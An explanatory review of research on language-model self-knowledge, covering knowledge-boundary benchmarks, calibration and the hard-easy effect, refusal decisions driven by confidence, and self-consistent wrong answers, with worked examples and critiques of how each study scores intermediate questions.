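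The shares from Gekhman and colleagues are close to that point. If the same invented error rates applied to their questions, counting WeaklyKnown questions as near 0 would put about 48% of the errors in the intermediate group and about 48% in the near-0 group. Counting them as intermediate, with the 40% error rate, would put 69% in the intermediate group. Whether self-evaluation fails mainly on intermediate questions could then depend on how one classifies questions that a model gets right once in 160 attempts.

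A benchmark's rule for intermediate questions can also change the number of errors it counts. Suppose the model in the table answers "yes, I know" to 90 of the 150 intermediate questions and "no" to the other 60. If the benchmark treats all 150 as known, it counts 60 errors on them. If it treats them all as unknown, it counts 90. If it leaves them out, it counts none.

### Questions nobody can answer

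SelfAware, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem of deciding what a particular model knows. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) describes SelfAware's questions as unanswerable in principle, because they are subjective, speculative or lack a scientific consensus. Each has an answerable counterpart. Yin and colleagues tested twenty models and used an automated detector to judge whether a response expressed uncertainty.

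SelfAware's unanswerable questions have no correct answers, so a model can't have a success rate on them. Its answerable questions may include some that a model gets right only part of the time, but SelfAware counts them all as known without sampling the model's answers. If a model can never answer one of these questions and correctly says so, it will seem to have misjudged its own knowledge. SelfAware tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions, but it can't show where they misjudge their own success rates.

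*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) compared eight ways of estimating whether a model knows an answer, using a dataset called "Sware", which appears to be SelfAware. Each method's overall score was the average of its score on answerable questions and the percentage of unanswerable questions it marked as unknown. The paper's own method did best, with 76.7 and 56.5, for an average of 66.6. Four of the others averaged between 49.5 and 49.9, no better than a method that treated every question as known and scored 100 and 0.

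### Searching for the boundary with entropy

Wang and Lu also built a system, Knowledge Boundary Discovery, that writes new questions for a given model. A stronger model asks the questions, and a small target model, such as ChatGLM3-6B, answers them. After each answer, the system calculates the response entropy, which is higher when the target spreads its probability over many possible words. To find questions on both sides of the boundary, the system rewards the stronger model for questions that make the entropy change sharply from one answer to the next.

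The system classifies low-entropy answers as inside the target model's knowledge and high-entropy answers as outside it. It also keeps a degree of belief for each question, which is 0.5 when the entropy is exactly at the threshold, but the final sets contain only the two kinds. Wang and Lu give 40 and 170 as example thresholds. A single threshold puts every intermediate question on one side or the other, while separate thresholds for the two sides would leave out the questions between them.

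These thresholds also may not correspond well to knowledge. With 100,000 possible tokens, the entropy of a single token can't exceed 17, so values of 40 or 170 must be totals over many tokens. A long answer could therefore cross the threshold even if the model states the same fact every time in different words. A short wrong answer that the model always gives would count as within its knowledge.

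Because the method uses entropy to decide which questions count as known, it can't test whether a model's self-evaluation matches its success rate. A researcher could use it to find candidate questions, then discard its labels and ask the target model each question many times.

### Five runs and one average

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of self-evaluation. It gave 18 models a wide range of tests, including a knowledge-boundary test with 453 difficult questions: all 198 from the Diamond subset of GPQA and 255 from HLE, a set of expert-level exam questions. The model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it sees the same question and answers yes or no when asked whether it knows how to solve it. It scores a point if it says yes and its answer was right, or says no and its answer was wrong.

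The researchers ran every question five times and averaged the results. This makes the overall score more stable but combines intermediate questions with all the others. Because of the ceiling on yes-or-no accuracy, even a model that knew its exact success rate on every question would lose points on the intermediate ones, and an average over all 453 questions can't separate that loss from real misjudgments.

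The temperature setting also hides some of the questions that a model would answer correctly only some of the time. Models that don't reason before answering ran at temperature 0 on this test, so their five answers to a question should be nearly identical. The reasoning models may vary more between runs. Because the benchmark includes GPQA questions, it could contain many questions that some models get right only sometimes.

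Li and colleagues list 20.2 as the random baseline for this test, but that is too low to show whether a model has any self-knowledge. A model that says yes or no at random will score 50 on average, however many questions it gets right. A model that gets 30% of the questions right and always says no will score 70. A score above 20.2 could therefore be far worse than what a model would get without any self-knowledge.

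The published self-awareness averages combine the knowledge-boundary test with three others, including one of whether a model recognises its own writing. The averages ranged from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. Because they include the other tests, they are weak evidence of how well either model knows what it can answer.

Li and colleagues' procedure produces five answers and five separate yes-or-no reports for each question, so the results could be sorted by success rate instead of averaged. The sorting would be rough with only five attempts per question, and the non-reasoning models would have to run at a higher temperature.

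### When every question counts as unknown

Şenol and colleagues take the simplest approach to labelling. They wrote 3,000 questions, called EHQ-3000, and count every one of them as unknown to every model they tested. There are 750 of each of four kinds:

- questions about people, places, works and other things that the researchers made up
- questions about events after the model's training data ends
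- questions about real but very obscure facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers have removed the answer

The first and last kinds have no answer that a model could know, but questions about obscure facts do. Across fourteen models, 23.6% of responses to these questions were correct and unhedged, compared with 4.8% for recent events. A model must reliably know some of these facts, and it probably gets others right only some of the time. The results can't separate the two because each model answered each question once, at temperature 0. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that their label for obscure facts means they expect models to find them hard to recall, and that a model may still know them.

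The scoring puts this intermediate material on the unknown side. The overall score is

0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of false answers + 0.25 × calibration,

where restraint is the share of responses in which the model declines or hedges, and avoidance is the share in which it doesn't give an unhedged wrong answer. Calibration is 1 minus the average difference between confidence and accuracy, counting only unhedged answers. Leaving calibration aside, declining to answer is worth 0.75, because it counts towards both of the first two parts. A correct unhedged answer is worth 0.45 and a wrong one is worth nothing.

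If a model has success rate p on a question, answering it therefore scores 0.45p on average, which is less than 0.75 even when p is 1. The best policy is almost always to decline, so a model can't raise its score by distinguishing the obscure facts it knows from those it half knows. That makes sense for a test of restraint, but it means the overall score can't be used to locate errors on questions in the middle.

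The highest score was 0.81, for Claude 5 Sonnet, and the lowest was 0.31, for GPT-4o mini. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged more often than Claude 5 Sonnet (86% of responses against 74%) but was much worse calibrated when it did answer (0.58 against 0.86). A model that shows more restraint can thus be worse calibrated, so a benchmark that combines restraint and calibration may rank two models closely for different reasons.

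### When models decline to answer

When a model declines to answer, it acts on a judgment of its own knowledge. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied these decisions in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first had to choose one of the four, which gave a measure of its confidence in that choice. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

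The researchers modelled the probability of declining as

σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the β values are fitted to the data. Difficulty is the fraction of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, with the options in a random order each time, so a higher value means an easier question. Including it separates the effect of a model's confidence from the effect of hard questions being hard in general.

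If β₀ is 4, β₁ is −8 and difficulty has no effect, the formula implies that the model declines half the time when its confidence is 0.5, 31% of the time at 0.6 and 4% of the time at 0.9. Its decisions are least predictable near the threshold of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a noisy estimate and a cutoff. But this threshold corresponds to a 50% success rate only if the model's confidence is accurate. The warning in the prompt also probably led the models to decline more readily.

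Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence affected whether a model declined to answer about ten times as strongly as the other factors they considered. Gemma declined less often when they shifted its internal activations in the direction associated with high confidence, and more often when they shifted them the opposite way. This is good evidence that confidence helps cause the decision. The confidence that models stated in words also predicted when they would decline, even after accounting for the confidence calculated from their output probabilities. But stated confidence was worse than the calculated kind at separating right answers from wrong ones, so these decisions depend partly on a less accurate signal.

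The analysis includes both confidence and success rates, but it doesn't test whether wrong decisions to decline or answer are concentrated on questions in the middle. The formula has a single term for difficulty, so it can only capture an effect that steadily rises or falls as questions get easier. Detecting a peak in the middle would require at least a squared term, or separate estimates for groups of questions. The difficulty scores also come from GPT-4o alone, so they don't measure how hard a question is for the other three models.

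Blind guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a success rate of 0.25, which counts as intermediate. A test of intermediate questions would have to separate those the model answers by blind guessing from those on which it has some relevant knowledge.

Asking a model for its confidence after it declines to answer doesn't solve the problem. Şenol and colleagues told models to report 0 if they had given no answer. Individual models did so after 7% to 80% of their refusals. Most models often reported 1 instead, and some gave values such as 0.95, perhaps to express confidence that declining was right. The researchers therefore left these reports out of their calibration score.

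An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues provides a more direct check, because it allows a rough estimate of how often a model would have been right on the questions it declined. They trained PaLM 2-S on a mixture of questions, half Unknown and half from the other three classes, and replaced the answers to the Unknown ones with "I don't know". The trained model declined 41.3% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, which is 36.3% of the whole test. A second version, trained on the same questions with their real answers, never declined and got 43.0% right.

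If the first version had answered every question and also got 43.0% right, it would have been right on about 16% of the questions it declined. This is only an estimate, because the two versions were trained differently. It is more certain that at least a fifth of the refusals were on questions the original model had answered correctly at least once, since only 33% of the test questions were Unknown.

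Those refusals could be on MaybeKnown questions, which would be errors on questions in the middle, or on WeaklyKnown ones, where declining is usually sensible. An accuracy of 16% is consistent with either, or with fewer refusals on HighlyKnown questions. Gekhman and colleagues had already assigned every test question to a class, so counting the refusals in each class would show where they occurred.

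## Does overconfidence appear at every difficulty level?

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that overconfidence varied with difficulty. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. But on the two easiest sets they were underconfident.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
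| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval (is this supplied answer right?) | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval (ages at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |

The table averages the published results for the 11 models. Weighted by the number of questions in each set, these figures give an overall confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 72%. Both are lower than the headline averages, but confidence still exceeds accuracy by 9 points. The accuracy for HaluEval is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it doesn't measure difficulty.

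Overconfidence has to shrink on easy questions, since a model that is right 96% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 4 points. This limit doesn't explain underconfidence, such as o3's on the reading questions, where it was right 98% of the time but its stated confidence was 76%.

The 86 logic puzzles help separate difficulty from subject matter, because they were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two Gemini models solved 95% to 97% of them and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven models solved 37% and stated 78% confidence on average. The first group was therefore 59 points more accurate but only 16 points more confident. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how readily they state high numbers.

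### Setting the difficulty in advance

These comparisons use averages over whole question sets, and each model answered each question only once. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which models guess people's ages at death, to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The questions vary the person's sex, the age already reached and the radius, which is how close the guess has to be. The radius is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a wider one makes the question easier.

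The score for a guess is the probability, according to US life tables, that such a person dies within the radius. For a guess of k and a radius of r, it is

p = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the probability that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. Suppose a person is 100, and the values of q at 100, 101 and 102 are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 (invented figures). A guess of 101 with a radius of 1 year then scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 0.73. A well-calibrated model would report a probability of 0.73 for that guess.

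Most models guessed ages well. Their average score was 53.4%, close to the 56.8% that perfect guesses would have earned. Their stated probabilities were much less accurate and showed a hard-easy effect, with overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. With a radius of 1 year, the models reported 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%.

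If each radius has a quarter of the questions, the published averages imply that the models reported an average probability of about 64% on the other two radii (5 and 10 years) combined, when the true probability was about 56%. On this rough estimate, the average gap fell from +25 points to about +8 and then to −12 as the questions got easier.

### What a weakly responsive report looks like

A simple way to describe this pattern is a report that rises with the success rate, but too slowly:

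c = a + bp, with b between 0 and 1.

The gap is then c − p = a − (1 − b)p, which falls steadily as p rises and is 0 where p = a/(1 − b). If that point is between 0 and 1, the model is overconfident below it and underconfident above it. The absolute gap is smallest at that point and grows in both directions, so it doesn't peak at intermediate values of p.

A line through LifeEval's published averages for the 1-year and 20-year radii has slope b = (0.805 − 0.342)/(0.920 − 0.096), or about 0.56, and intercept a = 0.29. Michael and colleagues don't fit such a line, and this one is calculated from only those two averages. It implies overconfidence below about p = 0.66 and underconfidence above it. For the two middle radii, it predicts a reported confidence of 60%, close to the 64% estimated above.

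For each model, Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which they define as 1 minus the best possible score. Because most guesses were nearly as good as possible, the coefficient is roughly 1 − b. A coefficient of 0 means that reported confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't change with difficulty. The average was 0.732 for the six chat models and 0.168 for the five models marketed as reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. The approximate gaps in this table are calculated from these coefficients and each group's average confidence and score. The last two rows are invented for comparison.

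| Report | b | Gap at p = 0.1 | Gap at p = 0.5 | Gap at p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line through the two LifeEval averages | 0.56 | +0.24 | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Chat models | 0.27 | +0.45 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Reasoning models | 0.83 | +0.07 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Constant excess of 0.15, up to a report of 1 | 1 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Constant report of 0.9 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.40 | 0.00 |

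"Overconfident at every difficulty level" literally means that a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by a constant amount, which doesn't fit either group. A model that constantly reports 0.9 is almost always sure, whatever the question. On a test of mostly hard questions, a constant excess and a constant report can be difficult to tell apart, because the model is overconfident on average in both cases.

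Yes-or-no scoring can again put the errors in the middle of the difficulty range. With a threshold of 0.5, the LifeEval line is wrong only on questions with p between 0.38 and 0.5.

### Chat models and reasoning models

The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the groups overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues count as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192, better than the 0.327 of Claude Sonnet 4, which they count as a reasoning model. The coefficients ranged from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. With that coefficient and an average reported confidence of 80%, Claude Haiku 3 behaved almost like a blind reporter.

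Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check each response for signs of memorisation. It found strong evidence in 71% to 72% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3, but in almost none from the Claude models or GPT-4o.

But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, had a coefficient of 0.180 on all questions and 0.177 on those where its response showed no sign of the tables. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with almost no strong evidence of memorisation, had a coefficient of 0.782. It is unclear how much the reasoning itself helps, because the models also differ in size and training, and the researchers asked all the models to give some reasoning before answering.

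There is less evidence from models released in 2026, and some of it, such as Suvarna and colleagues' results on computer tasks, looks more like constant overconfidence across difficulty levels. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* also found that all the models tested were overconfident about programming.

### Regression, or a failure to judge difficulty?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the hard-easy effect in people is a real bias. Michael and colleagues favour the view that it comes from regression to the mean, citing Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu (1994) and Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002). On this view, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy when questions get harder. The alternative is that people and models really do misjudge how hard questions are.

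Noisy measurements of success can also make a model that reports its probabilities perfectly appear to show the effect. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of samples to sort questions by difficulty and another to score the model's confidence. Such noise can't explain the LifeEval result, because the true probabilities come from life tables and have no sampling error.

Noise in the model's own information is harder to rule out. Suppose a model has only a noisy impression, s, of its success rate on each question, but knows that its average success rate is m. Its best estimate then moves the impression towards the average:

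c = m + b(s − m), where b = (variance of p)/(variance of p + variance of the noise).

This formula is exact if the success rates and the noise both follow normal distributions. If the two variances are equal, b is 0.5. If the average success rate is also 0.5, the model reports an average of 0.3 on questions with a success rate of 0.1, and 0.7 on questions with a success rate of 0.9. This is a hard-easy effect, but the model is making the best use of poor information. It is perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 30% of the questions for which it reports 0.3.

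If regression towards the average were the whole explanation, a model's mean estimate would equal its mean success rate, because moving estimates towards their average doesn't change that average. In LifeEval, the two were nearly equal for the reasoning models, at 53.5% and 54.2%. The chat models estimated 66.5% on average but scored 52.8%, so they also had a general excess of about 14 points that regression doesn't explain. Michael and colleagues likewise think noise doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because a model can lack relevant information without any sign that it is missing.

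It is also hard to see why estimates of difficulty would be noisy here, since the radius is written in each question and a range of 20 years is obviously easier to hit than a range of 1 year. A model that reports about 80% for both, as Claude Haiku 3 seems to have done, is not using difficulty at all, rather than estimating it poorly. If its information about difficulty were useless, the best report would have been its average score of 53%.

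Random error in the reports themselves could move the average report slightly towards the middle, because reports can't go below 0 or above 1, and any error that would push one past either limit gets cut off. With the noise from the earlier example, which had a standard deviation of 0.15, this would shift the averages for the hardest and easiest LifeEval questions by about 0.03 at most, compared with actual gaps of 0.25 and 0.12.

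LifeEval therefore gives good evidence of a real failure in most of the chat models, but the small effect in the reasoning models could be regression. However, LifeEval's questions involve uncertainty about the world. A demographer with the same tables would report the same probabilities as a perfect model, without knowing anything about the model being tested, whereas a model asked when an obscure poet was born has to judge whether its own memory is reliable. A model could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other.

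### Grouping by confidence or by difficulty

Whether a model is overconfident at every level also depends on how the researcher defines the levels. On LifeEval, Llama-3.1-70B's average confidence exceeded its average score by 18.5 points. Its calibration error, the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, was also 18.5 points. The two figures can be equal only if the model was not underconfident in any group. Yet its coefficient of 0.874 implies that it was underconfident, on average, on questions with a true probability above about 0.75.

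Both descriptions are correct. For example, the model gave 80% confidence to its answers on some easy questions, where that was too low, and on some hard ones, where it was far too high. On average, it was overconfident in these answers. A calibration chart can therefore show overconfidence at every confidence level even when the model is underconfident on easy questions.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They gave five models yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. All five were overconfident, by amounts ranging from 20 percentage points for o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. The models' confidence levels were very similar, so these differences came mostly from their accuracy. People recruited online answered 66% of the questions correctly, about the same as GPT-4o,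 and thought they had answered 70% correctly.

People and the best models were similarly overconfident when they claimed to be certain, but they differed at lower confidence. People were right 81% of the time when they said they were 100% confident and 54% of the time when they said 50%, so their overconfidence disappeared. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. Such a model that is right 85% of the time when it says 100% would be right only about 60% of the time when it says 90%.

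Sun and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least are also least able to recognise it. But reported confidence that changes only weakly with the success rate would also explain it. If confidence is c = a + bp, where p is the success rate and b = 0.4, confidence falls by 10 points when the success rate falls by 25. The model may be detecting real differences in difficulty but reporting them within a narrow range near the top of the scale. Because the researchers didn't group the questions by success rate, their results don't show which explanation is right.

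### Do models respond less to difficulty than people do?

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with results from a psychology experiment by Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008), in which people underestimated their scores on easy quizzes and overestimated them on hard ones. Moore and Healy explain this by regression, arguing that people know their own performance imperfectly and so make estimates that are too close to the average.

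The models answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert levels. They showed the same general pattern as people, but their confidence changed less with difficulty. When GPT-4o stated its confidence along with each answer, its calibration error was 3 points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right. If nearly all of that 49-point error was overconfidence, GPT-4o's average confidence on the chemistry questions was about 84%.

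The way the researchers asked for confidence made a large difference. In a method they call answer-free confidence estimation, the model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. It answers them in a separate prompt. Xu and colleagues also tried this on 100 questions from each of two sets with short written answers:

| GPT-4o on | Accuracy | Confidence stated with the answer | Accuracy, answer-free method | Confidence, answer-free method |
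| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | 31% | 87% | 36% | 25% |

When GPT-4o stated its confidence along with its answer, it was more confident on the harder set. With the answer-free method, its confidence was 50 points lower on the harder set, and its accuracy was 38 points lower. GPT-4o therefore had useful information about which set was harder, but the usual way of asking didn't reveal it. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, but they say the mechanism is unclear. Because the comparison used only two sets, it doesn't show whether GPT-4o could tell which individual questions were harder.

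The method didn't make the other models much more responsive. Llama-3-70B got 34% of the expert chemistry questions right, with a calibration error of 22 points. It got 90% of the college biology questions right, with an error of 17 points. If it was overconfident in chemistry and underconfident in biology, its average confidence was about 56% in chemistry and 73% in biology. That makes b about 0.3, close to the estimate for the chat models on LifeEval. Asking for its confidence before it answered mostly lowered the confidence it reported, which reduced the error on hard questions but increased it on college biology from 1 point to 17.

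Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gives an even clearer example of confidence that hardly changes. He tested six models on SimpleQA, first with no answer options and then with the right answer and three wrong ones to choose from. The options made the questions much easier:

| Model | Accuracy, no options | Calibration error | Accuracy, four options | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
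| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.45 | 73% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 0.61 | 65% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0.75 | 47% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.81 | 44% | 0.36 |

If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, adding that error to a model's accuracy gives its average confidence. The result is between 77% and 86% in all eight cases, while accuracy ranges from 5% to 73%. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, also fit this pattern. GPT-4o looks almost perfectly calibrated when given options, perhaps mainly because its accuracy rose to about the confidence it reports anyway.

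Chhikara also found that, without answer options, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.51 on questions about people, which were hardest for the models, and 0.35 on questions about places, where they did relatively well. This again fits overconfidence that grows with difficulty. But each figure is an average over questions with different success rates, so neither shows how well calibrated GPT-4o was on questions it got right only some of the time.

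### Do models know which questions are hard?

These studies define difficulty in different ways. LifeEval uses the best achievable probability, Xu and colleagues use both school level and the model's own accuracy, and Chhikara uses the type of question and whether it comes with answer options. School level is a rough guide to difficulty at best. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Sonnet got 52% of the college physics questions right but only 49% of the high-school ones.

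Bao and colleagues found that difficulty for models also agrees only moderately with difficulty for people on two sets of mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues found even less agreement about uncertainty, with a correlation of just 0.08 across questions between people's average confidence and the models'. A model whose confidence fell exactly when people found a question hard could therefore still be overconfident on many questions that were hard for the model.

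The variation in a model's answers can indicate how difficult a problem is even when its stated confidence doesn't. Bao and colleagues gave models seven rewordings of each problem and measured how often the answers disagreed. On two problem sets, this disagreement had rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53 with the share of other models that failed the problem. The variety of answers across repeated samples had a slightly weaker correlation, 0.51 on both sets. The model's average uncertainty about each next token had a much weaker one, at 0.26 and 0.24.

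Even among problems that the model had answered correctly, harder ones tended to produce more disagreement between rewordings, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.42. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem about complex numbers that 75% of the reference models failed. When the researchers reworded it seven times, the model chose the right option twice, chose a wrong one three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Someone who saw only the first answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on the wording.

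These correlations measure difficulty by how many other models fail, not by the model's own success rate. But they suggest that when a model's confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, the cause isn't always a lack of information. In some cases the model's answers vary with difficulty, but its stated confidence doesn't fully reflect this.

*Wrong and More Confident* (August 2026) more recently tested whether models can identify hard problems, using 38 models and 60 graduate economics problems. The correlation between a model's difficulty rating and its accuracy was only −0.185 (a perfect judge would be close to −1). The table covers 2,157 model-problem pairs, with ten attempts per pair. The last column is calculated from the other two.

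| Model's own difficulty rating | Success rate | Pairs never solved | Success rate on the other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 14% | 78% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 13% | 78% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 42% | 66% |

Many of the problems that a model never solved received the highest ratings. But among problems that a model solved at least once, success rates differed by only 12 points between the lowest and highest ratings. This gives some support to the idea that models evaluate themselves poorly on problems they solve only some of the time.

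But the models also underestimated the difficulty of most problems that were far beyond them. Of the roughly 440 pairs in which a model failed all ten attempts, about 64% had a rating of 7.5 or lower, and about 80 pairs had a rating of 4 or lower.

The same study also made problems harder by adding an irrelevant passage, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The models' difficulty ratings should have risen in response, but they fell by about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, a change small enough that it could be chance (p = 0.07).

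## Why are models sometimes sure of answers they always get wrong?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its success rate on that question is 0. If it also reports high confidence, the gap between its confidence and its success rate is close to 1. On a question it gets right half the time, that gap can be at most 0.5. Confident, consistent errors are therefore the strongest evidence against the idea that models misjudge their knowledge mainly on questions they answer correctly only some of the time.

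Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call wrong answers that a model keeps repeating self-consistent errors. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A separate language program compared the answers and treated two as equivalent if each implied the other. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers matched and as inconsistent otherwise.

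The low temperature makes this test easier to meet. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time, and that a single token decides between them. At temperature 0.5 it gives the wrong answer 94% of the time, and all 15 samples are wrong about 40% of the time. Some self-consistent errors could therefore be on questions that would fall at the lower edge of the intermediate range if sampled at temperature 1.

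A model can give a different wrong answer each time it is asked a question, so inconsistent errors don't always mean that it sometimes answers correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### How common are repeated errors?

Tan and colleagues counted errors on trivia and science questions for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 and 50, the self-consistent share rises from 14% to 33%. The models date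 from 2024, and a short search found no similar count for the leading models of 2026.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, counted a broader group of errors in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They varied the wording of each question, the instructions and the sampling settings, and looked for questions that a model got wrong every time without expressing doubt, even if its wrong answers differed. With about ten rewordings per question, these persistent errors made up 36% of all errors.

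For another 62% of errors, at least one rewording of the question produced the right answer. Gemma answered the median question in this group correctly under only 17% of rewordings, and Llama under 13%, so at least half of these questions had success rates below 20%. Adding that half to the persistent errors suggests that about two thirds of the wrong answers were on questions the model rarely or never got right. The share of self-evaluation errors on those questions may be different, because a model may report low confidence in a wrong answer.

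The models sometimes expressed uncertainty about their persistent errors. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of the total. However, a question stopped counting as a persistent error if the model expressed uncertainty under even one variation, so a user who asked it once might still get a confident wrong answer.

### Why agreement can be misleading

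A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to sample several answers and measure how well they agree. One such measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

−Σ q ln q,

where q is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 when all the answers agree. A simpler measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. The table applies both to ten invented answers to each of three questions, and the gap treats the simpler measure as the model's report.

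| Question | Sampled answers | Success rate | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | Paris 10 times | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 10 times | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Capital of Toledo District | Punta Gorda 5 times, Belmopan 5 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, not whether the answer is true. It is perfect for both Paris, which is correct, and Sydney, which is wrong because the capital of Australia is Canberra. The model only sometimes gives the right answer to the Toledo District question, Punta Gorda, and low agreement correctly indicates that it is unreliable there. Agreement does not reveal the error on the Australia question, which the model never gets right.

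If a model's success rate p is above 0.5, the right answer is the most common one, so agreement equals the success rate and the gap between them is 0 (ignoring sampling error). If p is below 0.5, a wrong answer can be the most common. Its share can be as high as 1 − p, so the gap can be as large as 1 − 2p, which is 0.2 at a success rate of 0.4, 0.6 at 0.2, and 1 at 0. The largest possible overconfidence therefore grows as questions get harder, but the actual gap depends on how concentrated the wrong answers are. The three different birthdays, for example, have an agreement of only 1/3.

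*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows the same weakness on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both far below the 0.69 of an even split between two answers. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes of the model's internal state reached 0.77 to 0.92.

Consistency across different prompts can be misleading too. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

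### Do other self-evaluations detect repeated errors?

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of error detector on two sets of answers for each model and dataset. One set contained right answers and self-consistent errors, and the other contained right answers and the same number of inconsistent errors. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs, averaged over two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The detector in the last row also uses the internal state of a second model that reads the first model's answer.

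| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy's performance falls the most, but this is nearly true by definition, because it measures disagreement among a model's answers and Tan and colleagues selected self-consistent errors for their lack of disagreement. It can even do worse than guessing, because right answers sometimes vary a little and so look less certain than these errors.

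P(True) is clearly worse at detecting self-consistent errors, but its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 across models and datasets, always above the chance level of 0.5. It therefore carries some information that agreement doesn't. However, AUROC measures only ranking, so a model could still be almost as confident in its self-consistent errors as in its right answers.

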